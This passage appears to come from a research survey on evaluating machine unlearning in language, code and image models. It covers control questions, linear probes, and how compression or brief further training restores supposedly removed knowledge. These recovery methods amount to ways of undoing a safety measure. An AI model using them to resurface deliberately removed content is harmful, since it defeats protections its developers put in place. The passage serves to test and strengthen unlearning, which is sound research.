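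A developer who has no retrained model for comparison can use matched control questions about material the model was meant to keep. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a test suite for models that handle pictures and text, counts a rise on the forget set as recovery of the removed content only if scores on the control questions don't rise by a similar amount. This rule can miss real recovery. After compression, a model unlearned by gradient ascent with KL regained 23.8 points of knowledge about the removed articles and 22.7 points on the retain set. The rule would classify this as general improvement, but the retrained model's score on the removed articles rose by only 2.9 points. Compression had restored knowledge of both sets that unlearning had damaged.

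A developer can also look for hidden knowledge without making the model produce it, by training a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the model's hidden states. *Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 paper on models that write code, applied probes to models trained to stop using outdated library functions. After each of four unlearning methods, the probes distinguished outdated calls from current ones as well as they did in the original model. A small amount of further training also brought the outdated calls back.

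The probe result alone doesn't show that the model still has usable knowledge of which functions to call. A probe is trained on labelled examples, and two calls with different names may be easy to tell apart in any model that can process code. Running the same probe on a model never trained on the library would test this. Even if the information is there, the model may not use it when generating code. The further training is better evidence because it changed the models' output, but it also needs to be tried on a model never trained on the library.

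Failing to recover removed content is weaker evidence than recovering it, because it shows only that the prompts, training runs and compression formats tested did not work. A model whose general abilities have been ruined also passes all of these tests. The developer should therefore report general ability beside every recovery score and give the number of attempts and training examples, since another attacker may use more.

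### Where attention edits lack the same tests

The main recovery studies on language models leave out attention edits. Gupta and colleagues tested three output losses and RMU. Yin and colleagues tested 14 methods, including RMU and many output losses, but not Attention Shifting or SIEVE. Attention Smoothing, which takes its target from altered attention but trains on outputs, is also missing. Recovery tests on attention edits are worth running because late attention heads in one unlearned model still raised the probability of the old answer. Results for ROME, AlphaEdit and other edits of feed-forward layers can't substitute for such tests.

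There is more evidence for image models, where UCE, MACE and Forget-Me-Not were each tested in at least one of the two fine-tuning comparisons. But both comparisons used versions of Stable Diffusion with separate cross-attention layers, so they don't cover models such as FLUX. Neither comparison included CASE, SPACE or AVCE.

The compression experiments above all used language models. UCE spreads small changes over a whole matrix, so by the simple rounding argument, compression could easily erase them. By Yuan and Yuan's argument, the changes should mostly survive, because a closed-form edit can calculate the new weights at high precision and doesn't depend on thousands of tiny steps. Compressing an edited image model to four bits and counting the horses in its images would show which prediction is right.
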